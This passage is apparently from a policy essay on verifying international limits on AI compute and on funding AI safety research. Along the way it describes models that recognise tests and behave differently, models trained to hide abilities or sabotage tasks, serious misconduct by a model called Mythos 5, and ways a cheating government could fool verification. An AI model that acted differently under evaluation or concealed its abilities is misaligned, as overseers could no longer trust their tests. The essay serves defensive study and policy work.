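MIRI thinks inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. The bigger obstacle is that no international body has the authority to carry them out. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 tools used by the UN's nuclear inspectors with possible AI equivalents. It rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low because of this lack of authority. A public database of news, shipping records and company announcements gets a high rating because researchers could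 build it without anyone's permission.

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, but a well-resourced government could extract the key from current chips and use another device to reply from the expected place.

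### Watching sites and power use

Inspectors could put meters on a data centre's power supply and network cables. Training a large model and serving a finished one to customers tend to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. The inspectors would first learn these patterns by recording jobs whose content they knew, much as seismologists used explosions of known yield.

An owner could evade these indirect methods by altering a forbidden training run until it looked like permitted work, the computing equivalent of decoupling a nuclear test. MIRI acknowledges that the methods are hard to protect against a determined cheater, especially as training techniques change.

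Power meters can also help inspectors estimate how much computing a cluster did, which they can compare with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues list converting electricity use into an amount of computing as an unsolved research problem, because the same chips can do very different amounts of useful work for the same power.

### Checking declared work

To check what the chips are running, inspectors could re-run a random sample of declared jobs. In outline, the method has these steps.

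1. While a job runs, security features in the chips or separate devices on the network record what went in and out.
2. The equipment turns the record into a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the record but would no longer match if anyone changed it. The inspectors keep the string.
3. The inspectors choose some jobs at random.
4. The owner supplies the full records of those jobs to a data centre that both sides trust, which checks them against the strings.
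5. The data centre re-runs all or part of each job, compares the results and tells the inspectors only whether the job followed the rules.

Some leading chips already have suitable security features, called confidential computing, although nobody has shown that these could withstand an attack by a major government. Adding new features to future chips would be harder. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a government might suspect that a rival had hidden something inside. A separate monitoring device can use simpler, older chips, which both sides could make together or inspect more easily.

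Random sampling is efficient if the forbidden work is among the declared jobs. If a share *p* of those jobs breaks the rule and inspectors check *n* of them at random,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of declared jobs that break the rule | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of jobs when that total is large. In a data centre that ran a million jobs, 299 checks would cover only 0.03% of them. But a cheater could put all the forbidden work into one enormous job, which inspectors would probably miss if they picked jobs from a list. They should instead divide the computing time into equal blocks and sample those, so that a job using 1% of the time makes up 1% of the blocks.

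The example also assumes that the test never makes a mistake. If it detects only half of the violations it examines, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger problem. Two runs of the same AI job can differ slightly because of rounding, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. If 0.5% of compliant jobs fail the test, an honest owner has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 checks. Without careful calibration, inspections could lead to false accusations like those of the 1980s.

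Sampling declared jobs fails if the chip owner never declares the forbidden ones. Inspectors could re-run every declared job without finding a violation. To detect one, they would have to notice that the chips had done more work than the owner declared.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors' estimate of the total work is accurate to within 5%, the owner could hide 360,000 chip-hours, equal to running 500 chips all month. That may be too little to matter at one data centre, but an owner who did the same at 20 of them would have the equivalent of 10,000 chips. This accounting would also not reveal a data centre that the inspectors did not know about.

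### Limiting the connections between chips

A treaty could also restrict how quickly groups of chips exchange data. Large training runs need fast connections because chips working on different parts of the job must keep combining their results. Running a finished model usually requires much less communication between groups.

For example, a model might have a trillion adjustable numbers, each needing a two-byte update. If every group of chips had to send a full set of updates after each training step, each group would send two terabytes per step. That would take 40 seconds over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, but nearly four and a half hours over a one-gigabit link.

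The limit would stop working if developers learned to train with less communication between the groups. If the groups exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the slow link would add an average of just 32 seconds to each step. Harack and colleagues assume that training spread over many small data centres will eventually work almost as well as training in one place. If so, inspectors would have to monitor small data centres too, and connection limits would be useful only alongside other checks.

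### A jointly trusted data centre

The data centre that re-runs the sampled jobs would itself be a difficult project. Rival governments would have to build it together, inspect all its equipment and watch it continuously, without either seeing the data inside. Each side could submit secret tests and receive only the results.

Such a centre could also confirm what a model had been tested for. If a developer submitted a weaker model for testing than the one it used, the commitments recorded earlier would reveal the switch. These commitments would not help if the right model behaved better because it detected the test, as some models in the AI Security Institute's experiments may have done. MIRI considers the science of evaluation still immature.

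Nobody has built a centre of this kind for AI. Its main weakness is that it would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets in one place, making it an obvious target for hackers. Harack and colleagues call for a roadmap to show how it could be made secure enough. The governments would also have to agree on where to put it, since the host country might seize the equipment if the treaty collapsed.

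### How long the methods would take

The published time estimates are rough and mostly cover groups of methods.

| Method | State of development | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by inspection | Uses current technology | Almost immediate, once governments agree |
| Separate devices to monitor power and networks | Parts exist; engineers are building pilots | As little as several months of focused work |
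| Security features already in chips | Available in some leading models | A fairly quick start, for those chips only |
| New security features in chips | Research and design | Several years to reach a useful share of chips |
| Limits on connections between chips | Proposal | Months if separate devices can enforce them; years if chips need a new design |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Proposal | A few years, as part of a complete system |

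The estimate of several months covers building and installing the devices, but not proving that a government couldn't defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get round both the chip features and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. A better guide to the time needed is Harack and colleagues' overall judgement that governments cannot verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That forecast by specialists in the field may also be too optimistic, as Vela Uniform's managers were about a problem with fewer parts.

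Some methods need no new technology. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, which might also uncover a hidden data centre. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 20 people know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 64%. With five people, it falls to 23%.

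### What the limit should measure

Inspections are useful only if the rule they check is worthwhile. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each next piece. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options, so a lower score means better prediction.

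Developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. These must be on a logarithmic scale, because perplexity itself cannot go below one. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed requiring safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

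Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. A limit based on perplexity would reflect at least some of this progress, which a limit on compute misses. A staff member at the evaluation organisation METR made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and called the measure an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The details below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

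Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but on Anthropic's measure of overall capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137 on the capability measure, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

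Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game. A developer could change how it trained a model so that the score got worse but the model did not, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

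OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Scores are also hard to compare across companies because each company divides text into pieces differently and trains on different data.

Test-ban negotiators had a similar difficulty with seismic magnitude. It was easy to measure, but the same magnitude corresponded to different yields in Nevada and Kazakhstan because the rock was different. Seismologists could correct for this because the rock at each site stayed the same. But the relation between perplexity and capability changes whenever a company improves its later training, and the company can also manipulate the perplexity score.

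Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, so the two scientists disagree less than this suggests. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks this speedup, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants more attention to AI's share of development work and to progress in monitoring.

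These measures are more directly related to the danger, but a rival government would find them much harder to check than perplexity. It could test a model's perplexity on a secret text in a jointly trusted data centre, but to measure how much AI had helped with research, it would have to study the company's daily work. Perplexity may therefore be most useful as an early warning. A large improvement could trigger tests of the finished model, but a model with a poor score should still be tested.

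### Calls for a new Vela

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, two companies that build verification technology describe the request and say they want researchers to match the ambition of Project Vela and the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

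Both companies have begun experiments. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Taps on the network record the data passing between the machines, and the system recomputes some of the work to check what the chips ran. The company is also studying power use and ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped.

Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of Nvidia H100 chips, where a government-funded red team plays the cheater and tries to defeat the verification methods. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is better than letting a company test its own product, and it gives the red team the role Albert Latter played when he worked out how to muffle an explosion. Amodo and Lucid clearly stand to gain from more funding for their field. Both projects also involve far fewer chips than the thousands a treaty would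 cover. They are roughly at the stage test detection had reached when scientists had tried small charges but not yet a nuclear explosion in a cavity.

Baker and colleagues also want independent teams to attack the methods. They suggest this could be done by companies, by intelligence agencies or through a contest run by the American standards agency NIST. They name AI safety institutes, charities and DARPA, the successor to the agency that ran Vela, as possible funders. Harack and colleagues would add public rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, and would keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

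None of this work is yet on the scale of Vela Uniform, which by its second year was spending at a rate of nearly $700 million a year in 2024 dollars. The only public money the two companies mention in their account of their experiments pays for the red team.

### Objections to the effort

Better algorithms could make a working verification system obsolete. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a training run that takes 16,000 chips today will take 1,000 in four years, which would put it below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor. Governments could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have to visit more sites and intrude on more ordinary users. Governments might eventually have to include powerful consumer graphics chips too, which are much harder to track.

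Some critics doubt that AI offers anything as solid to measure as a nuclear weapon does. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI experts have not agreed on a comparable test for whether a model will cause harm. This is a serious objection to a treaty that requires models to be "safe", but a weaker one to a treaty that limits the number of chips in a training run, because inspectors can count chips. The count may still be a poor guide to the danger.

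Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They think it may be too early for military AI treaties and suggest starting with voluntary exchanges of information. Harack and colleagues, though optimistic about data centres, are also pessimistic about weapons such as drones, because armies are unlikely to let rivals examine the software in them.

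Governments may not agree to limits on AI even if researchers find ways to verify them. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and many American officials wanted to keep testing regardless of what seismologists could detect. Governments that see AI as a source of military or economic power may likewise prefer no limits. Some may also reasonably fear that the inspection system could leak secrets or give whoever controls it power over other countries' computing.

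That is a reason not to expect research alone to produce a treaty, but research that starts only after political agreement may finish too late. Vela's best method arrived too late for the 1963 negotiations, and the AI equivalents may need five years. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments could quickly strengthen if they later wanted to. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones.

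## Choosing a design for AI safety research

Monitoring nuclear tests is a natural model for checking limits on AI chips, but most AI safety research has other aims and may need a different design. Each of the four older programmes depended on conditions that AI only partly meets. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is sounder for deciding how to fund research and check the results than for judging how dangerous AI is.

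### Reserving a share for safety

The genome ethics programme could rely on a fixed share of the genome project's budget because the project had a large public budget, lasted for years and did work that was easy to tell apart from ethics. AI also has some large public budgets. A 5% share of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion would be $250 million, and a third would be about $1.7 billion. But companies do most of the research on frontier models, and setting aside a share of public money would not change how they divide their own budgets.

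*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. At the time, only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The paper justified the one-third figure by what was at stake, without calculating what that share would buy. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to the Canadian news site The Logic.

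Companies have not come close, judging by the few published figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superhuman AI over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, and notes that the White House accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety.

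A law would have to specify whether safety's share is of research compute or of all compute. Gan's example is a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If safety received a third of the research compute, its share of the total would rise to about 18%. A third of all compute would be nearly twice as much.

Safety research is harder to define. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also makes it a better product. A company that spent 6% on safety could meet a 20% quota by relabelling ordinary work, without starting any new research. Two attempts to measure the share used methods that would not hold up in a legal dispute. Anthropic's estimate relied on best-effort labels, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which measured the share from outside, used a language model to classify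 publications by their titles.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, suggested a way round the problem in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Companies would have to reserve perhaps 5% of their compute at first and 25% later, and publish the results and most of the code from all the work they did with that compute. A company that used it for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's newest code, because publication would reveal it. Any capability advance that still came out of the work would also become available to everyone.

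Keeping safety's share of compute constant may also be the wrong choice. Gan modelled a period of rapid AI progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project example. Raising safety's share from 5% to about 15%, with customers bearing the loss, cut the chance to 58%. Starting with more than a third of a company's compute in safety and reducing the share later cut it to 51%, for the same total loss to customers. Early knowledge helped more because it reduced all the later risk. These percentages follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The advantage of starting early also depends on safety methods continuing to work on later models, which nobody can yet promise.

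### Promising to buy a safety product

A promise to buy, as with vaccines, needs a specification that an independent tester can check. Bengio and Hinton's group suggested such promises for AI safety, along with prizes. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends prizes for problems with a clear goal but no obvious best team or method.

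A device that detects undeclared training runs fits that description. A government could promise to buy a certain number if the device met a specification such as this:

1. On a cluster of 1,000 chips, it flags at least 95% of undeclared training runs above an agreed size.
2. It wrongly flags no more than 1% of permitted jobs.
3. Independent attackers cannot use it to extract the chip owner's secrets.
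4. It still meets the first three conditions after a red team has spent six months trying to defeat it.

The promise to buy the device matters because governments may be the only customers. The promise alone would not be enough for a small company, which also needs equipment to develop the device on. Fist and colleagues estimate that one rack of advanced AI hardware costs over $3 million and that an ideal cluster for prototypes would cost tens of millions. A government could combine push and pull funding by lending developers a shared cluster and paying for the finished device on delivery.

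Nobody can yet write a similar specification for a method of controlling an AI system more capable than its supervisors. Testing the method would require such a system, and the system might pass by recognising the test. If the contract named a benchmark score instead, the seller would be paid for raising the score, whether or not the method worked. Without a better specification, a purchase promise would repeat the VaxGen mistake, so grants with regular reviews suit this work better.

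### Paying to secure somebody else's models

Cooperative Threat Reduction worked best on weapons that their owners wanted to get rid of. AI companies want to keep their models, so the closer parallel is the help Russia accepted with guarding its warheads. For AI, this would mean guarding a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards.

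Companies, like the government, want to prevent the theft of model weights, but they may be unable to do it alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government assistance. Fist and colleagues want American defence and intelligence agencies to agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility.

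Cash would be a poor form of aid, because a rich company would probably use it in place of money it already planned to spend on security. A government can offer help that the company cannot buy. It can share secret intelligence about foreign hackers and test the company's defences with attackers of similar skill.

The company might still refuse. Government engineers inside its network could see trade secrets or unreported incidents and pass them to a regulator, and foreign customers might suspect surveillance. Before any work began, the two sides would need to agree on what the engineers could see and whom they could tell, which the Americans failed to do at Mayak.

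Paying a rival country is much harder to arrange. The United States and China both have reason to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists. But Fist and colleagues also recommend that American spies gather intelligence from Chinese AI executives, research leaders and computer systems. That may be sensible, but it gives Chinese companies a strong reason to turn away American security engineers. A well-guarded model also remains useful to its owner, unlike a dismantled missile, so the paying country would be strengthening a competitor. And guarding a model does nothing once its developer has published it for anyone to download. The two governments could more easily publish general security methods for each to apply at home, without visiting the other's sites.

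### Finding known answers to test against

Seismologists calibrated their methods on explosions whose yield they knew. Alignment researchers can create a similar test case by deliberately training a fault into a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

| Question | A case with a known answer | Why the result may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Can testers find a hidden aim? | Researchers train a model to pursue a secret aim | An aim that arises by accident may leave different traces |
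| Can testers reveal an ability that a model conceals? | Researchers train a model to fail unless it sees a password | A model may conceal an ability in a way nobody planned |
| Can people supervise a model that knows more than they do? | Non-experts supervise answers that experts can check | Future models may do work that no expert can check |
| Does a monitor catch sabotage? | Researchers instruct a model to sabotage some of its tasks | A model acting on its own may choose its moment better |
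| Would an unaltered model behave differently if it could escape control? | None | |

The third column is the AI version of the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan, because a test that works on planted aims may work less well on aims that arise by accident. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and their test finds 90% of planted aims and wrongly flags 5% of models without hidden aims. If the test works equally well on accidental aims, a pass lowers the chance to under 3%. If it finds only half of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 12%.

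To measure that gap, a programme needs faults that nobody planted. Companies could keep a copy of every model in which they later discover serious misconduct, as happened with Mythos 5, and mix these copies with sound models in blind tests. There will be few such models at first, so the programme should start collecting them early. Researchers can only gather indirect evidence on the question in the last row.

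### Proposals for one large programme

Some proposals would put much of this work into a single national project. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called for one, and Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) gives it five functions:

1. bringing the leading companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules
2. building secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks
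3. compelling the companies to work together on alignment, and to train and test risky models in those data centres
4. letting outside scientists study the inner workings of large models
5. giving the government its own computers for training models.

Hammond would sort research into three tiers, as biologists do with laboratories. Companies could do low-risk work freely. For medium-risk work they would have to disclose their plans and accept audits, and they could do the riskiest work only in the government's data centres.

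The plan was partly a capability programme. Hammond wanted the government to spend several billion dollars on models more powerful than companies could then afford, to discover the models' dangers early. GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had cost at most an estimated $200 million to train. Several billion dollars would no longer put a government ahead. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The isolated data centres look more useful now than in 2023, because AISI's test of Mythos 5 went wrong on a system with internet access.

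The original Manhattan Project also had problems that an AI programme could repeat. Its secrecy did not keep out Soviet spies. Wellerstein recounts that it cost five times the first estimate and that its purpose shifted from deterring Germany to bombing Japan. The purpose of a centre that studies dangerous models could shift in a similar way, to supplying them to the armed forces.

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan-style programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that Apollo was a better model because it was public and civilian. They argue that a secret military project would feed public distrust, as its association with weapons did for nuclear power, and could push China into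 a more dangerous race. Their programme would cover seven things:

- spreading AI through the economy
- practical civilian uses
- neglected technical approaches
- safety and security research
- national data
- energy supply
- diplomacy with China.

Openness suits most safety research, because other people have to check and use the methods. But safety is only one of the proposed programme's seven parts, so it would have to compete for money with power stations and AI tutors. Chessen and Martell estimate that a programme on Apollo's scale would cost about $100 billion a year today.

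Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US project to develop AGI less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the country should centralise AGI development. The paper proposes seven safety features. Staff would have protected ways to report danger and express dissent. The project would have rules for pausing, a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of a new model, and risk monitors separate from the people managing the risks. Other staff would prepare for crises with rival countries, develop verification technology and set limits on research done by AI.

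For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But fast warnings help only if somebody is willing to stop, and a project created to build AGI before China would have strong reasons to continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that such a US national project would carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

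Two American proposals from 2026 are narrower. Fist and colleagues want CAISI, the US testing centre, to lead a consortium with industry that would set targets for verification technology, provide test equipment and run prizes. They would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would authorise $100 million, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Both plans keep the people checking AI systems separate from the people building them. This separation makes the plans better safety programmes than a national AGI project, though they would do less to control what companies build.

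### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

One objection is that safety research can raise capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They combined these into one capability score, choosing the combination that captured the most variation between models (about 71%).
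3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 79% and 62% with capabilities. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these alignment benchmarks behaved much like capability tests. A company could improve its alignment scores just by training a larger model.

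The two benchmarks mostly measure which answers people or other models prefer, which is very different from whether a model has a hidden aim. The models are also old. A correlation across models does not establish that a particular safety method makes a model more capable. A funder can test that directly by comparing the same model with and without the method, and can give priority to methods that improve safety much more than capability. The test is worth the trouble because, in Gan's model, a regulator who had to set fixed shares in advance lost much more from not knowing whether safety work also advanced capability than from not knowing how productive that work was.

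Better protection may also encourage companies to take more risks. If a safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from each release from 1% to 0.5%, but the company then makes three releases instead of one, total risk rises from 1% to about 1.5%. This is a reason to link safety research to limits on total risk, such as the monthly ceiling the AI Futures Project proposes. But it is a weak reason to do no research, because competition may push companies to release the models even without better safeguards.

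### Can a government programme keep up?

Companies have most of the models, experts and compute. At the October 2026 exchange rate, an annual budget of £100 million would cover about one day of the compute spending OpenAI expected in 2026. A public programme should therefore leave companies to do the research they already have reason to pay for. It can instead compare rival companies' models, attack their safeguards and publish failures. Without access to frontier models, it can still study less capable ones that anyone can download, but it would learn less about the newest risks.

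AI may also change faster than budgets do. Fist and colleagues cite evidence that the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months. If that continued for five years, the length would grow nearly 400-fold, so a method that worked in the first year would need to be retested repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues recommend rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a capability milestone, and a funder could release money in the same way. The funder should also let researchers move money from salaries to compute. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open safety problem in about the time two human researchers took to achieve 23%. The experiment covered only one problem, but it suggests that a fixed staffing plan could soon become wasteful.

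Public money might steer the field in the wrong direction, by attracting people who relabel their existing work or by favouring whatever the first reviewers liked. The form of a grant can also unintentionally steer a field. Dolan and colleagues report that a review in 2000 suggested NIH's standard research grant might explain why the genome ethics programme had produced so few legal, philosophical and economic studies. To limit the damage, a government can use several sets of reviewers, start with small grants and reserve some money for critics of the main approach. Some weak projects will get funded as a result, but that is acceptable while nobody knows which approach will work.

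The hardest objection to answer is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues warned of this in 2023, and AISI encountered it in experiments in 2026. A programme that judged its success only by models' behaviour in tests could reward training that taught them to recognise tests. Programmes should also fund methods that depend less on a model's cooperation, such as examining its internal workings, monitoring it in real use and restricting what it can do if it misbehaves.

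### Dividing £500 million

Suppose a government has £500 million to spend over five years. On the first view, the main risk is that developers do not know how to make models reliably follow their intentions. On the second, developers could make their models safe enough but won't take the time, because nobody can check whether rivals are doing the same. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Use of the money (£ million) | Main risk: alignment is unsolved | Main risk: an unchecked race |
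|---|---|---|
| Grants for alignment research | 150 | 40 |
| Blind tests on models with known faults | 120 | 30 |
| Compute and secure access to frontier models | 100 | 20 |
| Verification devices, test clusters and red teams | 30 | 220 |
| Promises to buy verification equipment | 0 | 80 |
| Help with securing model weights | 25 | 35 |
| Reserve for new problems | 60 | 60 |
| Independent evaluation | 15 | 15 |

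The first division relies on grants because nobody can specify the finished product. Its £150 million in grants would pay for 300 projects at an average of £500,000 each. The division spends nearly as much on blind tests, so that managers can tell which projects produced a method that works.

The second division can use purchase promises because verification equipment is easier to specify. Of the £220 million, £60 million might buy test clusters. The other £160 million would employ 160 engineers and attackers for five years at £200,000 a year each. Fist and colleagues cite some estimates that barely 50 people in the world now work on technical verification, so the programme would have to start slowly and recruit from chip design and computer security.

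Each division keeps some money for the other view, because a government that changed its mind in the third year would otherwise have no experienced teams to expand. The managers should also write down at the start what would change their minds.

On the first view, developers will adopt a good alignment method once they have one. Suppose that by the end of the third year a method has passed the blind tests and adds less than 5% to the cost of running a model, but most leading developers refuse to use it for fear of falling behind. The main obstacle would then be competition, and the managers should move most of the remaining grant money to verification.

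On the second view, developers can make models safe if they have time. The managers could test this by arranging for several companies to delay a release by six months and apply the best available methods. If blind tests found serious faults about as often after the delay as before it, a verified agreement to slow down might still give developers time, but they would not know how to use it. The managers should then move money from verification engineering to alignment research. They should leave the purchase promise in place until its deadline, because companies will have relied on it when investing.
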